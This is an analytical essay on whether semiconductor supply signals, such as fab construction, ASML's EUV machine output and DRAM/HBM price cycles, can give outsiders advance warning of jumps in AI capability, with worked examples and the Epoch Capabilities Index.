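# Semiconductor supply cycles as advance warning of jumps in AI capability

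## From chip order to stronger model: terms and time lags

Semiconductor supply cycles are the swings between shortage and surplus that arise because chip makers need months or years to expand production, while demand for chips can change much faster. Companies that build artificial intelligence now drive a good part of that demand. They train their models on specialised chips, and according to Epoch AI, in *AI scaling*, more computing power, electricity and data have consistently led to better performance. (Epoch AI is a research organisation that gathers public data on AI, and much of what outsiders know about the supply of AI chips comes from its estimates.)

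If stronger AI needs more chips, and chips take a long time to make, outside observers might be able to see a jump in capability coming by watching chip supply. Whether they can depends on how long each step between a chip order and a finished model takes, and on how much of a new model's gain comes from extra chips.

### The path of one chip

A designer such as Nvidia first places an order with TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer that controls about 90% of the world's most advanced chip making. TSMC then produces the logic die, the piece of silicon that does the arithmetic, in a fab, a factory that makes chips on silicon wafers. Epoch AI estimated in March 2026 that this happens roughly 16 weeks before the finished chip ships. The designer also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. About eight weeks before shipment, TSMC joins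 the dies and the memory into one chip using an advanced packaging process called CoWoS, so the memory must arrive by then. Epoch treats all three timings as uncertain ranges.

Because of these lags, Epoch counted wafers from about September 2024 through August 2025 to find out which ones went into the AI chips of 2025. Counting the wafers of calendar year 2025 instead would leave out the first third of the relevant production and include wafers for chips that shipped in 2026. The lags also apply only to a chip that already has a slot on an existing line. If the lines are full, the designer has to wait longer, as designers did for packaging from 2023 on.

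After shipment, manufacturers mount the chips in servers, which data centre operators then install and connect. Work on the building must start much earlier. *How Long Does It Take to Power a Data Center?* (Lovely, 2026) gives 18 to 24 months for the shell in most US markets and, citing the property company JLL, an average national wait of four years for power. Yet the largest AI sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Presumably their builders avoid the ordinary queue for grid power by choosing sites that already have it or by generating their own.

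Construction on this scale is a useful signal because it is hard to hide. Epoch AI tracks the big US campuses through satellite images, permits and company disclosures. It has used these to forecast that the first phase of Microsoft's Fairwater site would open in March 2026 and the whole site by September 2027, and that the first phase of Meta's Hyperion would open in January 2028. An observer can therefore know roughly where and when a large block of computing power will switch on, sometimes years ahead, but cannot tell from a permit what the owner will use it for.

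The next step is the training run, the long computation that sets a model's internal parameters. Epoch AI found that training time for leading language models has grown by about 1.4× a year since 2020. It expects run length to level off at around nine months by about 2027 (90% range 2025 to 2029). Longer runs make poor economic sense because chips and methods keep improving, so a developer that starts a very long run risks losing to a rival that starts later with better ones. After the main run, the developer does post-training, which is further training that teaches the model to follow instructions, use tools and work through problems. The developer then tests the model and releases it.

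The steps of known length add up to a rough minimum time lag. A die made today ships in a chip after about 16 weeks. If the chip goes straight into a training run, the main training ends about 29 weeks from now for a three-month run, or about 55 weeks from now for a nine-month run. Installation, post-training and testing add more time. A training cluster also needs tens of thousands of chips, which do not all ship in the same week.

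Lead time is the time from an order, or a decision to add capacity, to usable output. Warning time is the time from a hardware signal becoming public to the release of the more capable model it pointed to. Suppose a manufacturer decides in January to build a packaging line, announces it in April, and gets usable output the following January. A lab trains on the extra chips and releases a stronger model that October. The lead time is 12 months and the warning time is 18. If the first public signal had instead been a sales report in March of the second year, the warning time would have been seven months, and the lead time would still have been 12.

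How much extra supply a shortage calls forth is a question of supply elasticity. This is the percentage change in the quantity supplied divided by the percentage change in price that caused it, over a stated period:

supply elasticity = % change in quantity ÷ % change in price

The definition of supply elasticity includes a period because chip makers can do so little quickly. In an invented example, the price of a chip rises by 50% and stays there. After three months, the maker has increased output by 5% on its existing lines, an elasticity of 0.1. After two years, it has opened new lines and output is up 60%, an elasticity of 1.2. Because the same price rise can produce such different figures, an elasticity quoted without its period is of little use.

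### Four factors behind a training run

Chips are only one of the things that determine how much useful computation goes into a model. For any one training run:

effective training compute = compute stock × share given to training × time × algorithmic efficiency

"Compute" means computing power, and the compute stock is the total computing power of the AI chips installed at a given date. Because chips differ, analysts express the stock in H100-equivalents, which measure each chip against Nvidia's H100. Epoch AI (2026) divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's. The rate of Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times the H100's, so a million TPUv7s count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI, in *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, put the world total at more than 15 million. That figure counts chips sold or delivered, so it will be somewhat higher than the installed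 stock whenever chips are waiting for a building or for power.

The share is the fraction of the stock used for this run. The rest goes to other companies, other experiments and inference, which means running finished models to answer users. Time is the length of the run. Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a developer gets from each unit of computation, and algorithmic progress means getting the same capability from less computation through better methods.

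The table starts from an invented baseline and raises the result tenfold in five different ways.

| Case | Stock (H100-equivalents) | Share | Time | Efficiency | Effective H100-weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1 million | 4% | 3 weeks | 1 | 120,000 |
| More chips | 10 million | 4% | 3 weeks | 1 | 1.2 million |
| Larger share | 1 million | 40% | 3 weeks | 1 | 1.2 million |
| Longer run | 1 million | 4% | 30 weeks | 1 | 1.2 million |
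| Better methods | 1 million | 4% | 3 weeks | 10 | 1.2 million |
| A mixture | 2 million | 10% | 3 weeks | 2 | 1.2 million |

Someone watching fabs, memory makers and packaging lines would notice the second row, see a doubling in the last, and see nothing in the other three.

The factors do not have equal room to grow. A share cannot exceed 100%, and the nine-month limit caps the time, so a developer whose runs already last three months can at most triple their length. The stock has no such ceiling, but it can grow only as fast as factories make chips. Epoch AI's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* estimates that the stock has grown about 3.3× a year since 2022, a rate at which a tenfold rise takes 23 months. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the computing power added each quarter grew roughly 6× in 2023 but has grown only about 2.5×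 a year since 2024. If additions keep growing at 2.5× a year and few chips are retired, the stock's growth will settle towards the same rate, and a tenfold rise will take about 30 months.

A single company's compute can grow faster than the world's. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimated the growth of Anthropic's spending on compute at 4× a year and OpenAI's at 3×. Spending is an imperfect stand-in for chips, but a company growing at 4× a year would reach ten times its starting level in about 20 months. So when effective training compute rises tenfold in well under a year, most of the increase probably comes from something other than chip supply.

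Past growth in raw training compute, which leaves algorithms aside, also came from several sources. Epoch AI estimates that the number of chips accounted for about 40% of it among the top ten models and 48% among the top five, and that longer training contributed about a third of the total since 2018. A small extra term is the share of their peak speed that chips reach in practice, which the four-factor identity includes in efficiency. Epoch found that this share improved by about 1.1× a year, though only 22 models had usable data.

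The share is the hardest factor to see from outside. Epoch AI estimates how much computing power the largest developers use, but its totals combine research, training and inference. Chip ownership is also a poor guide. Anthropic and OpenAI mostly rent their chips from cloud companies, so computing power can pass from one lab to another without anyone ordering a chip. Google owns a lot of computing power that its lab, Google DeepMind, cannot use, because Google rents it out or needs it elsewhere.

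User demand also affects the share of chips used for training. Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, found that demand for tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply them. If companies move chips to inference to keep up, the total stock of chips can grow substantially while training runs do not. However, newer chips are better at inference than the 8-bit measure implies, which could leave more chips for training. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, found that inference capacity for models working as agents grew 4.6×, compared with only 2.6× for ordinary compute capacity. Each chip can then serve more users, and a company could use some of the freed capacity for training. Counting H100-equivalents would not show which effect was larger.

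A company can reassign existing chips far more quickly than anyone can build new ones. For this reason, some people worry about hardware overhang, which is computing power that exists but is not yet used for the strongest possible AI. Capability could rise quickly once that computing power is put to this use.

### Measuring the capability

An observer needs a scale for capability to tell whether a jump occurred and how large it was. A single benchmark (a standard test for AI models) is a poor scale because, as Epoch AI notes, benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, meaning that the best models score too close to full marks to be told apart. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) avoids this problem by combining results from many benchmarks into one score for each model.

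The statistics come from educational testing, where examiners must compare students who sat different papers. In Epoch AI's *Methodology*, a model's expected score on a benchmark is

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability (its ECI), D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α, the slope, sets how sharply scores rise around that difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Two benchmarks in the index, WeirdML and ARC-AGI, have the same difficulty of 145.4 but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. Going from an expected 20% to an expected 80% takes about 35 ECI points on the first and 13 on the second. Epoch estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, from benchmark results alone. It makes no assumption about how capability relates to release date or to compute. For the question of whether chips foretell capability this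 is a real advantage, since a scale with compute built into it would find the link whether or not it existed.

The index's units are arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and scores are meaningful only relative to each other. Epoch intends a ten-point gain to be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. When the index launched, five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the METR time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model can complete. Epoch acknowledges that developers can tune models to particular benchmarks, which would inflate their scores.

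A capability jump is a gain clearly above the recent trend, measured in index points or months ahead of trend. Epoch AI found that the best index score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. At that rate, a model seven points above the trend is about six months ahead of it.

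On 4 November 2026, Epoch switched from a frequentist calculation to a Bayesian one that gives a range of plausible values for every model. Bogaart and colleagues report that scores for models stronger than GPT-4 moved by about one point on average. That is nearly a month of progress at the trend rate, and individual models may have moved more. Scores from before and after the switch should therefore be checked before they are used in the same calculation.

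Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November 2026, is an example of such a check. It scored 174 under the new method. The record in early September was 162.5, scored under the old method by Claude Fable 5, which was released on 9 June. Five months of trend would have added 5.8 points to that record, but the actual gain was 11.5, which puts Fable 5.2 about five months ahead. A one-point shift from the new method would change that result by less than a month, so most of the jump would remain. The ordinary uncertainty in the scores is a bigger problem, because Claude Fable 5's 90% interval ran from 159.3 to 165.8, a range equal to more than five months of trend.

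Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, objects to how the new method treats perfect results. The formula cannot handle a score of exactly 100%, so Epoch replaces it with 99.9%, and the choice of replacement affects how much a perfect result raises a model's ECI. This matters most for strong models with perfect scores on older tests, which are the models most likely to look like jumps in capability.

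### Scoring a signal

Each case has the same five entries. The first is the signal, such as an order, a construction permit, a sales figure or a price. The second is the date the signal became public, which may be long after insiders knew. The third is the date of the capability, meaning the day a developer released the model. The fourth is the warning time, the number of months between those two dates. The fifth records any failure, either a miss or a false alarm. A miss is a capability jump that no hardware signal preceded. A false alarm is a signal of a change in capability that did not come. This includes warnings of a slowdown, so a chip shortage that was supposed to hold AI back counts as a false alarm if the index stayed on trend.

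The entries follow two rules. First, a false alarm needs a deadline, because otherwise any failed prediction could be excused as late. The deadline comes from the production chain, since a developer needs at most about nine months of training, plus post-training and testing, once the chips are running. Second, growth alone does not count as a signal of a jump. The compute stock has grown severalfold every year since 2022 and models have improved every year, so an observer who predicted better models from more chips would have been right each time without foreseeing anything unusual. Only a departure from the trend in supply can be tested as a warning of a departure from the trend in capability.

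## New chip factories and lithography machines: the longest notice

A company that wants to build a new chip factory has to announce its plans early, because it needs land, permits, workers and often a subsidy. The announcement is therefore about the earliest sign outsiders get that more chips are coming. How much notice it gives depends on how long the company takes to get from an empty site to its first sellable wafer.

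### What a fab needs before its first sale

A chipmaker must first choose a site. According to *No Permits, No Fabs* (VerWey 2021), a policy brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a modern fab needs a large plot with little seismic activity, around five million gallons of water a day, as much electricity in a year as 50,000 homes, skilled workers nearby, good transport, and room for the suppliers of gases and chemicals. In the US the company must then get permits. A Clean Air Act permit can take 12 to 18 months for a large project. Full federal environmental reviews for all projects averaged 4.5 years between 2010 and 2018, but a fab needs one only if the government's involvement counts as a "major federal action", and VerWey feared that a subsidy might.

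Builders then put up the shell and the cleanroom, the dust-free hall where the machines stand. Semiconductor Digest reports figures from Herbert Blaschitz of Exyte, a company that has worked on close to 300 fabs. A big new fab costs more than $20 billion, including $4 billion to $6 billion for the building. Its cleanroom can cover 40,000 square metres and hold 2,000 tools, each needing about 50 connections to utilities such as power, gases and water.

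Most of the remaining money goes on tools. The hardest to get is the extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine, which prints the finest chip layers. Only the Dutch company ASML makes it. One machine fills 40 freight containers, carried by 20 trucks and three cargo planes. ASML builds and tests it in the Netherlands, takes it apart, then rebuilds and retests it in the customer's fab, which takes many months.

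Once the tools are installed, engineers run test wafers and try to raise the yield, the share of chips on each wafer that work. A wafer costs about the same to process whatever its yield, so a fab that raises its yield from 40% to 80% doubles its output of working chips without buying more machines.

### How long construction takes

VerWey measured the middle part of this sequence, from the start of construction to the start of production. He used World Fab Forecast, an industry database, to study 635 greenfield fabs, meaning fabs on new sites, that began construction in 1990 or later and production by 1 December 2020. The average time was 682 days, and it varied a good deal by region.

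| Region | Average days | Months |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | 584 | 19.2 |
| South Korea | 620 | 20.4 |
| Taiwan | 654 | 21.5 |
| Europe and Middle East | 690 | 22.7 |
| China | 701 | 23.0 |
| Americas | 736 | 24.2 |
| Southeast Asia | 781 | 25.7 |

TrendForce's *Opening of TSMC Kumamoto Plant Nears, Yet Delay in Arizona Plant* (2024) gives the 736 days as the US average, but VerWey calculated it for the Americas, where the US has most of the fabs. His separate US figure rose from 665 days in the 1990s to 918 in the 2010s, while the number of new US fabs fell from 55 to 22. Taiwan's figure barely changed, from 610 days to 642, and China got faster after 2010.

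VerWey attributes part of the American slowdown to permits. His data cannot show much of that effect because he counts from the start of construction, which leaves out the time companies spent on permits beforehand. His sample also omits fabs still unfinished in December 2020, so it misses slow projects from the late 2010s. The true US average for that decade is therefore probably above 918 days.

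Blaschitz described a much wider gap, with about 20 months for one very large fab in Taiwan, 38 months in the US and 34 in Europe. His Taiwanese figure is close to VerWey's, but his American one is 14 months longer than VerWey's for the Americas. Most of the difference comes from what they counted. Blaschitz's American figure runs from permitting and design to the first production wafers. If construction takes 30 months, as it did on average for US fabs in the 2010s, another eight months of permits and design would bring the total to 38. He chose the Taiwanese plant as an example of speed, and it is unclear whether its 20 months include design. VerWey's largest Taiwanese fabs, those with at least 100,000 wafers a month, took 24 months on average.

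Neither estimate covers the expansion of existing fabs, which TSMC and Samsung do often and which an outsider has less chance of noticing.

### TSMC in Arizona

On 15 May 2020, TSMC (2020) announced a fab in Arizona with a capacity of 20,000 wafers a month. It planned to start construction in 2021 and production in 2024. Construction began in April 2021, according to the Arizona news outlet KTAR, and builders finished the shell in July 2022, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC Completes Construction of 5nm Fab 21 in Arizona*. That December, TSMC (2022) still expected production in 2024.

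In July 2023 TSMC's chairman, Mark Liu, said the company had too few skilled workers to install the tools at its Arizona fab and moved production to 2025, KTAR reported. Gordon (2023), in *TSMC complains it can't find enough skilled workers*, added that TSMC might have to fly in engineers from Taiwan. The fab ran its first engineering wafers in April 2024. By September its trial production matched that of a sister plant in Tainan, according to the Phoenix Business Journal, and Hawkins (2024), in *TSMC's Arizona chip production yields surpass Taiwan in win for U.S. push*, reported early yields better than Taiwan's. In its 2024 annual report, TSMC called the yields comparable and said high-volume production began in the fourth quarter of 2024.

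So the plant opened in the year TSMC had first given, but only barely. An observer who pushed the date back in 2023 because of the chairman's statement ended up with a less accurate forecast than one who kept the original date.

The whole process took 53 to 55 months for TSMC's Arizona fab. About 11 months passed before construction began, 15 were spent on the building's frame, 21 on fitting it out up to the first engineering wafers, and six to eight on reaching volume production. Construction to production took at least 42 months, a year longer than the US average for the 2010s. *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026) described the fab in July 2026 as still ramping up to full output.

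The second Arizona fab has been harder to date. In December 2022 TSMC expected it to start in 2026. The company later said 2027 or 2028, and its web page on the project eventually listed 2028. TSMC then moved the date forward again because of demand for AI chips. By October 2026 the building was complete and workers were installing tools, with volume production due in the third quarter of 2027, according to 张 (2026), in *台积电法说会*, a Chinese account of TSMC's earnings call. Chen gives September 2027 for the arrival of tools at the third fab. TSMC broke ground on a fifth fab on 4 December 2026 and has given no production date for it, according to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026).

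Fabs in Taiwan come with shorter notice. On the same October call, TSMC announced an extra 3-nanometre fab in Tainan, with volume production due in the first half of 2028, 15 to 20 months away. (The nanometre figure names a manufacturing generation, and smaller is newer.) Companies can announce a fab later where they can build it faster, so the longest warnings come from the places where building is slowest.

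### A ceiling from EUV machines

Fabs outside China's own chip industry all depend on ASML for their EUV machines, so one can estimate a combined limit for them. Dylan Patel, who runs the research firm SemiAnalysis, did so in a March 2026 interview, *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*.

He started from one gigawatt of Nvidia's Rubin chips, that is, enough chips to fill a data centre that draws a gigawatt of power. This takes about 55,000 wafers of 3-nanometre logic, 6,000 of 5-nanometre logic and 170,000 of memory. A 3-nanometre wafer goes through an EUV machine about 20 times, so the main logic dies need 1.1 million passes. The memory and the other logic bring the total to roughly 2 million. A machine handles about 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time:

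passes per machine per year = 75 × 8,760 hours × 0.9 ≈ 590,000

machines per gigawatt a year = 2,000,000 ÷ 590,000 ≈ 3.4

Patel rounds this to 3.5. He estimated that chip makers already had 250 to 300 machines, and that ASML would ship 70 in 2026, 80 in 2027 and slightly over 100 a year by the end of the decade. That adds up to about 700 machines in 2030, enough to make 200 gigawatts of AI chips a year at 3.5 machines per gigawatt.

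This ceiling comes from the 700 working machines. One year's shipment of 100 would add only about 29 gigawatts to annual output. Chip makers keep EUV machines for ten years or more, so the ceiling rises slowly and an outsider can see it well in advance. OpenAI's Sam Altman wants a gigawatt a week by 2030, which would take about a quarter of the ceiling.

ASML's own plans already exceed Patel's figures. In July 2026, ASML (2026) put its capacity for low-NA EUV machines, the standard type, at about 65 for the year. It planned 30% more for 2027 and was looking into another 30% for 2028. On the earnings call (Benzinga, *ASML Holding Q2 2026 Earnings Call*, 2026), executives accepted a figure of 85 for 2027, and an analyst calculated 110 for 2028.

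| Year | Patel, March 2026 | ASML, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 70 | about 65 |
| 2027 | 80 | about 85 |
| 2028 | no figure | 110, under study |
| 2030 | slightly over 100 | no figure |

ASML could therefore pass Patel's 2030 rate two years early, and its chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said it could do so in its existing cleanrooms. Patel had expected slower expansion because specialist suppliers make the mirrors and the light source in small numbers and cannot train new staff quickly. By October ASML had concluded that even the larger plan would fall short of demand in 2027 and 2028 and was looking for capacity beyond the second 30%, according to Evertiq's *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028* (2026).

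These changes affect the 2030 ceiling less than one might expect. If ASML ships 110 machines a year from 2028 on, chip makers will have 730 to 780 machines in 2030, enough for 209 to 223 gigawatts. If shipments instead keep growing by 30% a year, chip makers will have 840 to 890 machines, enough for about 240 to 254 gigawatts.

Faster machines also add capacity. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, said that the 30% more machines planned for 2027 would provide roughly 45% more wafer capacity because newer models process more wafers an hour, and that upgrades to older machines would add to this. Patel left out such improvements for simplicity, which makes his estimate of 200 gigawatts too low, but he also inflated it by assuming that every machine would make AI chips, when phones and PCs will still need chips.

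Dylan Patel's interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, raised the further objection that chip makers could go back to older 7-nanometre lines. Dylan Patel thought this possible if computing power became valuable enough, but unlikely on a large scale. A model runs across many chips at once, and the older process fits less computing power on each chip, so more data has to travel over the slow links between them.

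The price of the machines has little effect on how many are bought or built. Three and a half of them cost about $1.2 billion, while the data centre capacity they make possible costs about $50 billion, so buyers would pay far more than ASML charges. According to Patel, ASML has never raised its price by more than the machine's performance improved. ASML decides how many to build based on its order book, so dividing the growth in its output by the change in its price doesn't give a meaningful supply elasticity.

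### Phone chips into AI chips

TSMC did not mention AI when it announced the Arizona fab in 2020. When it moved up the fab's start in October 2024, it was reporting "extremely robust" demand for AI chips. No observer in 2020 could have inferred from the plans that the fab would be used for AI chips.

The size of the effect is equally open. A fab with 20,000 wafers a month makes 240,000 a year. At Patel's 55,000 wafers per gigawatt, that would be enough logic for about 4.4 gigawatts of AI chips a year if the fab made nothing else, and for none if it made only phone processors. (The first Arizona fab makes 4-nanometre chips, so this is a rough conversion.)

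AI chip supply can also grow without a new fab. Patel says Apple took the vast majority of TSMC's 3-nanometre output in 2025 and is now moving to 2 nanometres. His interviewer cited a SemiAnalysis estimate that Nvidia would have around 70% of the 3-nanometre wafers by 2027. A shift that large would put far more logic into AI chips without new construction. TSMC can also convert older lines. LaPedus (2026), in *ASML posts results; Intel Puts High NA EUV Into Production*, quotes an analyst at the investment bank TD Cowen who says TSMC is converting some 28-nanometre capacity in Taiwan to 3 nanometres.

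Changes of this kind can happen within weeks. Patel says that in the third quarter of 2025 Google's planned output of TPUs, its own AI chips, rose several times in six weeks, largely because Google had agreed to sell chips to Anthropic. When Google later asked for more, TSMC offered only 5% to 10% extra for 2026. Patel says he pieced this together from supply-chain data. If he is right, a large shift in who would have computing power took place without any public announcement of new capacity.

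The Arizona plant therefore scores poorly as a warning of a capability jump. The plan became public on 15 May 2020. If finishing a chip takes 16 weeks and a short training run takes three months, a model trained on Arizona-made dies could not have appeared before about the middle of 2025, five years later. Outsiders cannot tell which model that was, because TSMC makes the same kinds of die in Taiwan, so the date of the capability and the warning time cannot be determined from public information. Meanwhile, developers released several generations of stronger models using chips from other plants.

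The signal may improve once little capacity is left to switch from other products to AI chips. Patel thinks this point is near, because Nvidia is now the largest customer of both TSMC and the memory maker SK Hynix, so little phone and PC production is left to displace. Judging by his own numbers, though, there still seems to be some slack, at least in EUV machines. He expects the US to add about 20 gigawatts of data centre capacity in 2026. At 3.5 machines per gigawatt, that would occupy 70 machines, about a quarter of those installed at the start of the year. Chips for other countries would raise that share, but many AI chips are made on older processes that need fewer EUV passes, which would lower it.

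He expects EUV machines to become the tightest limit in 2028 or 2029, and a rough calculation gives a similar date. If annual additions of 20 gigawatts grew 2.5-fold a year, the recent growth rate for additions of computing power, they would reach 125 gigawatts in 2028 and over 300 in 2029. ASML's plans would give chip makers 510 to 560 machines by the end of 2028, enough for about 150 gigawatts a year, so demand would exceed that limit during 2029. This could happen later, because newer chips do more computing per watt and gigawatts should therefore grow more slowly than computing power. Until then, the limit is too far above current output to help an observer predict the next model.

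## The memory-chip cycle, 2016–2026

Memory prices are published every month, so outsiders can track them more closely than factory plans, which a company announces once, years ahead. The processors in an AI server use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and the rest of the server uses ordinary DRAM, the working memory also found in phones and PCs. When AI companies order more servers, memory should become scarcer and more expensive before any model trained on those servers comes out. But memory prices were rising and collapsing long before AI companies bought much memory, so a price rise alone is weak evidence of growing AI demand.

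### Why memory booms and busts

DRAM chips are built to shared standards, such as DDR5 for current PCs and servers, so chips from different makers do much the same job and buyers choose largely on price. Few companies make DRAM. In the third quarter of 2026, Samsung took 37.8% of DRAM revenue, SK hynix 28.7% and Micron 20.6%, according to figures from the research firm TrendForce reported in Evertiq's *DRAM revenue jumps 24.5% as cloud giants keep ordering* (2026). A memory fab costs billions to build and much less to run, so its owner keeps it going as long as the price covers the running costs. In a glut, each maker is reluctant to stop production before its rivals do.

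TechInsights' *Why the AI Memory Shortage Could Keep DRAM and NAND Prices High* puts the time from groundbreaking to meaningful output at three to five years for a leading-edge memory fab, so the capacity that would end a shortage comes late. The makers all see the same high price and decide to build at about the same time, so their new lines also open together years later.

Economists describe such markets with the cobweb model, whose name comes from the shape its path makes on a graph of price against quantity. Makers decide how much to produce by looking at last period's price, and buyers then bid until the price fits whatever arrived. In an invented market, demand and supply are

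demand: Q = 100 − P

supply: Q = 10 + 0.8 × last period's price

At a price of 50, buyers want 50 units and makers supply 10 + 40 = 50, so nothing changes. Now demand rises to 120 − P and stays there. Makers have already planned for 50 units, so the price rises to 70, where buyers want only 50. At that price, makers produce 66 units the next time, and the price drops to 54.

| Period | Last period's price | Supply | New price |
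|---|---|---|---|
| Before the rise | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 70 |
| 2 | 70 | 66 | 54 |
| 3 | 54 | 53.2 | 66.8 |
| 4 | 66.8 | 63.4 | 56.6 |

The price converges on about 61, where 120 − P equals 10 + 0.8P, and each swing is a fifth smaller than the one before. By then, a single rise in demand has produced two booms and two busts. Someone who took the second boom, when the price reached 66.8, as a sign of new demand would have been wrong, because demand had not changed since period 1.

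The swings shrink only because buyers in this example respond to price more strongly than makers do. If buyers respond half as strongly, demand is 75 − 0.5P, and the market still starts at a price of 50 and a quantity of 50. When demand rises by the same 20 units, the price goes to 90, then 26, then 128, and the swings keep growing. TechInsights thinks real buyers have become less sensitive to price, because an AI company that economises on memory gets less out of its servers and would rather pay. If that is right, the model predicts a very high peak and then a deep fall once the new fabs open. Real makers remember earlier busts and do not assume that today's price will last, which should make the swings milder.

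### Two booms and two busts, 2016–2023

The 8-gigabit (1-gigabyte) DDR4 chip for PCs is an old part with a price series that covers the whole cycle. TrendForce's price service, DRAMeXchange, records the contract prices that large buyers pay for it. The October 2026 figure is from TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets*.

| Date | Contract price | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| September 2018 | about $8 | top of the 2017–18 boom |
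| End of 2019 | under $3 | bust |
| Summer 2021 | about $4 | top of the 2020–21 boom |
| September 2023 | about $1.30 | bust |
| October 2026 | $27.50 | shortage |

The last figure exaggerates the general rise, because makers have been phasing DDR4 out.

In 2017 and 2018, phone makers put more memory in each phone while cloud companies filled data centres. Server memory peaked at about $1.00 per gigabit in 2018, according to Counterpoint Research (2026), a market research firm. Micron's revenue rose from about $12 billion in its 2016 financial year to $30 billion in 2018, then fell to $21 billion by 2020. Its investment lagged its revenue, with spending on plant and equipment rising from under $5 billion in 2017 to nearly $10 billion in 2019, when prices were already falling. Producers make the same mistake in the cobweb model.

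The next boom, during the pandemic, was smaller. People working from home bought PCs, and companies bought servers to support them. When those purchases fell in 2022, customers used up the chips they had in stock instead of ordering more, and Micron's revenue fell from $31 billion in 2022 to under $16 billion in 2023.

This time the makers cut investment sharply. Micron reduced its spending on plant and equipment from about $12 billion to under $8 billion. SK hynix said it would cut its 2023 investment by more than half, and Samsung halted work in early 2024 on the fifth line at Pyeongtaek, its largest site. Investment in flash memory, which stores data when the power is off, was also cut, and Tom's Hardware's *Here's why HBM is coming for your PC's RAM* traces today's tight flash supply to the price collapse of 2022.

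These cuts left the industry short of cleanrooms. A maker can buy tools and fill an empty cleanroom fairly quickly, but if it has none, it has to build one first. When demand came back in 2025, there was hardly any empty space. TrendForce found that Samsung and SK hynix could expand their lines only modestly and that Micron would have to wait for a new fab in Idaho (EMSNow, *Micron Reveals Three Culprits Behind Memory Crunch*).

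### The shortage of 2025–26

The cycle turned in the second half of 2025. On 29 October, TrendForce's *Tight DRAM Supply to Boost DDR5 Contract Prices* (2025) raised its forecast for that quarter's rise in ordinary DRAM prices from 8–13% to 18–23%, citing data-centre expansion by the big cloud companies. According to I-Connect007's *Price Rally Drives 4Q25 DRAM Revenue Up 29.4%*, Samsung's average price rose by about 40% that quarter, well above even the raised forecast.

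Revenue for the whole industry then grew as follows. The figures are from TrendForce, except the one for the first quarter of 2026, which is from Counterpoint.

| Quarter | DRAM revenue | Rise on the previous quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | $41.4 billion | 31% |
| Q4 2025 | $53.6 billion | 29% |
| Q1 2026 | $97 billion | 81% |
| Q2 2026 | $154.7 billion | 60% |
| Q3 2026 | $192.6 billion | 24.5% |

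Almost all of this revenue growth came from higher prices. Evertiq's *DRAM industry revenue surges 59.5% in Q2 as supply lags demand* (2026) describes growth in memory shipments that quarter as modest. Counterpoint put shipment growth at about 4% in the third quarter. TMTPost's *机构：三季度全球DRAM营收逼近2000亿美元，同比大增369%* (2026) makes clear that the 4% is a change from the previous quarter, though it could be mistaken for a yearly figure in TechRadar's report, which sets it beside a 369% year-on-year rise in revenue.

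Price rises have since slowed. TrendForce expects ordinary DRAM prices to rise 10–15% in the last quarter of 2026. Price ceilings in long-term agreements now cover nearly half of all purchases, and phone and PC makers can hardly absorb further increases. EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026) reports that TrendForce expects quarterly increases to shrink during 2027, from 5–10% in the first quarter to 0–5% in each of the last two. Compounded, the 2027 forecasts imply a further rise of 8–31% over the year.

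Slower price growth does not necessarily mean that supply has caught up. According to Evertiq's *Memory boom* (2026), Micron expects supply to get even tighter in 2027 and 2028, and its gross margin has reached 87%. Han (2026), in *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%*, quotes industry sources who expect the leading makers to ship 30–50% less for two or three quarters. This is hard to reconcile with TrendForce's forecast that shipments will grow. Perhaps Han's sources are customers without long-term agreements, who get whatever supply is left after the cloud companies' orders.

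Analysts disagree about whether a bust will follow. IDC's *Why the memory market is still tight* (2026) argues that memory is no longer a cyclical commodity, because AI demand builds on itself and makers have learned to hold capacity back. The argument about capacity is stronger, since restraint by three dominant companies would weaken the supply response that drives the cobweb. But the makers are now committing very large sums to new fabs, which is hard to reconcile with restraint. The claim about demand can't be properly tested until those fabs open.

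### Why HBM takes so many wafers

Micron reported a three-to-one trade ratio between HBM and DDR5 in its *Fiscal Q1 2026 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2025), meaning that the wafers used to make one gigabyte of HBM could instead make three gigabytes of DDR5. The ratio rises with each new generation of HBM. TechInsights (2026) puts it at three to four.

HBM yields less working memory per wafer than ordinary DRAM partly because the vertical wires through every layer and the very wide connection to the processor take up silicon that could have stored data. The rest of the loss comes from stacking. If a stack has 12 layers and each has a 98% chance of being added without a fault, only 0.98¹² ≈ 78% of stacks work, and a faulty stack wastes its good layers too. Tom's Hardware explains that thinning the wafers and making the vertical wires also lengthen production by adding steps.

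If a memory maker moves 10 of every 100 wafers from DDR5 to HBM, those 10 wafers yield only as many gigabytes as about 3.3 wafers of DDR5. Together with the remaining 90, that makes nearly 7% fewer gigabytes shipped, even with the factory running at full capacity. Official figures for bits shipped can therefore stay flat while AI chips get much more memory.

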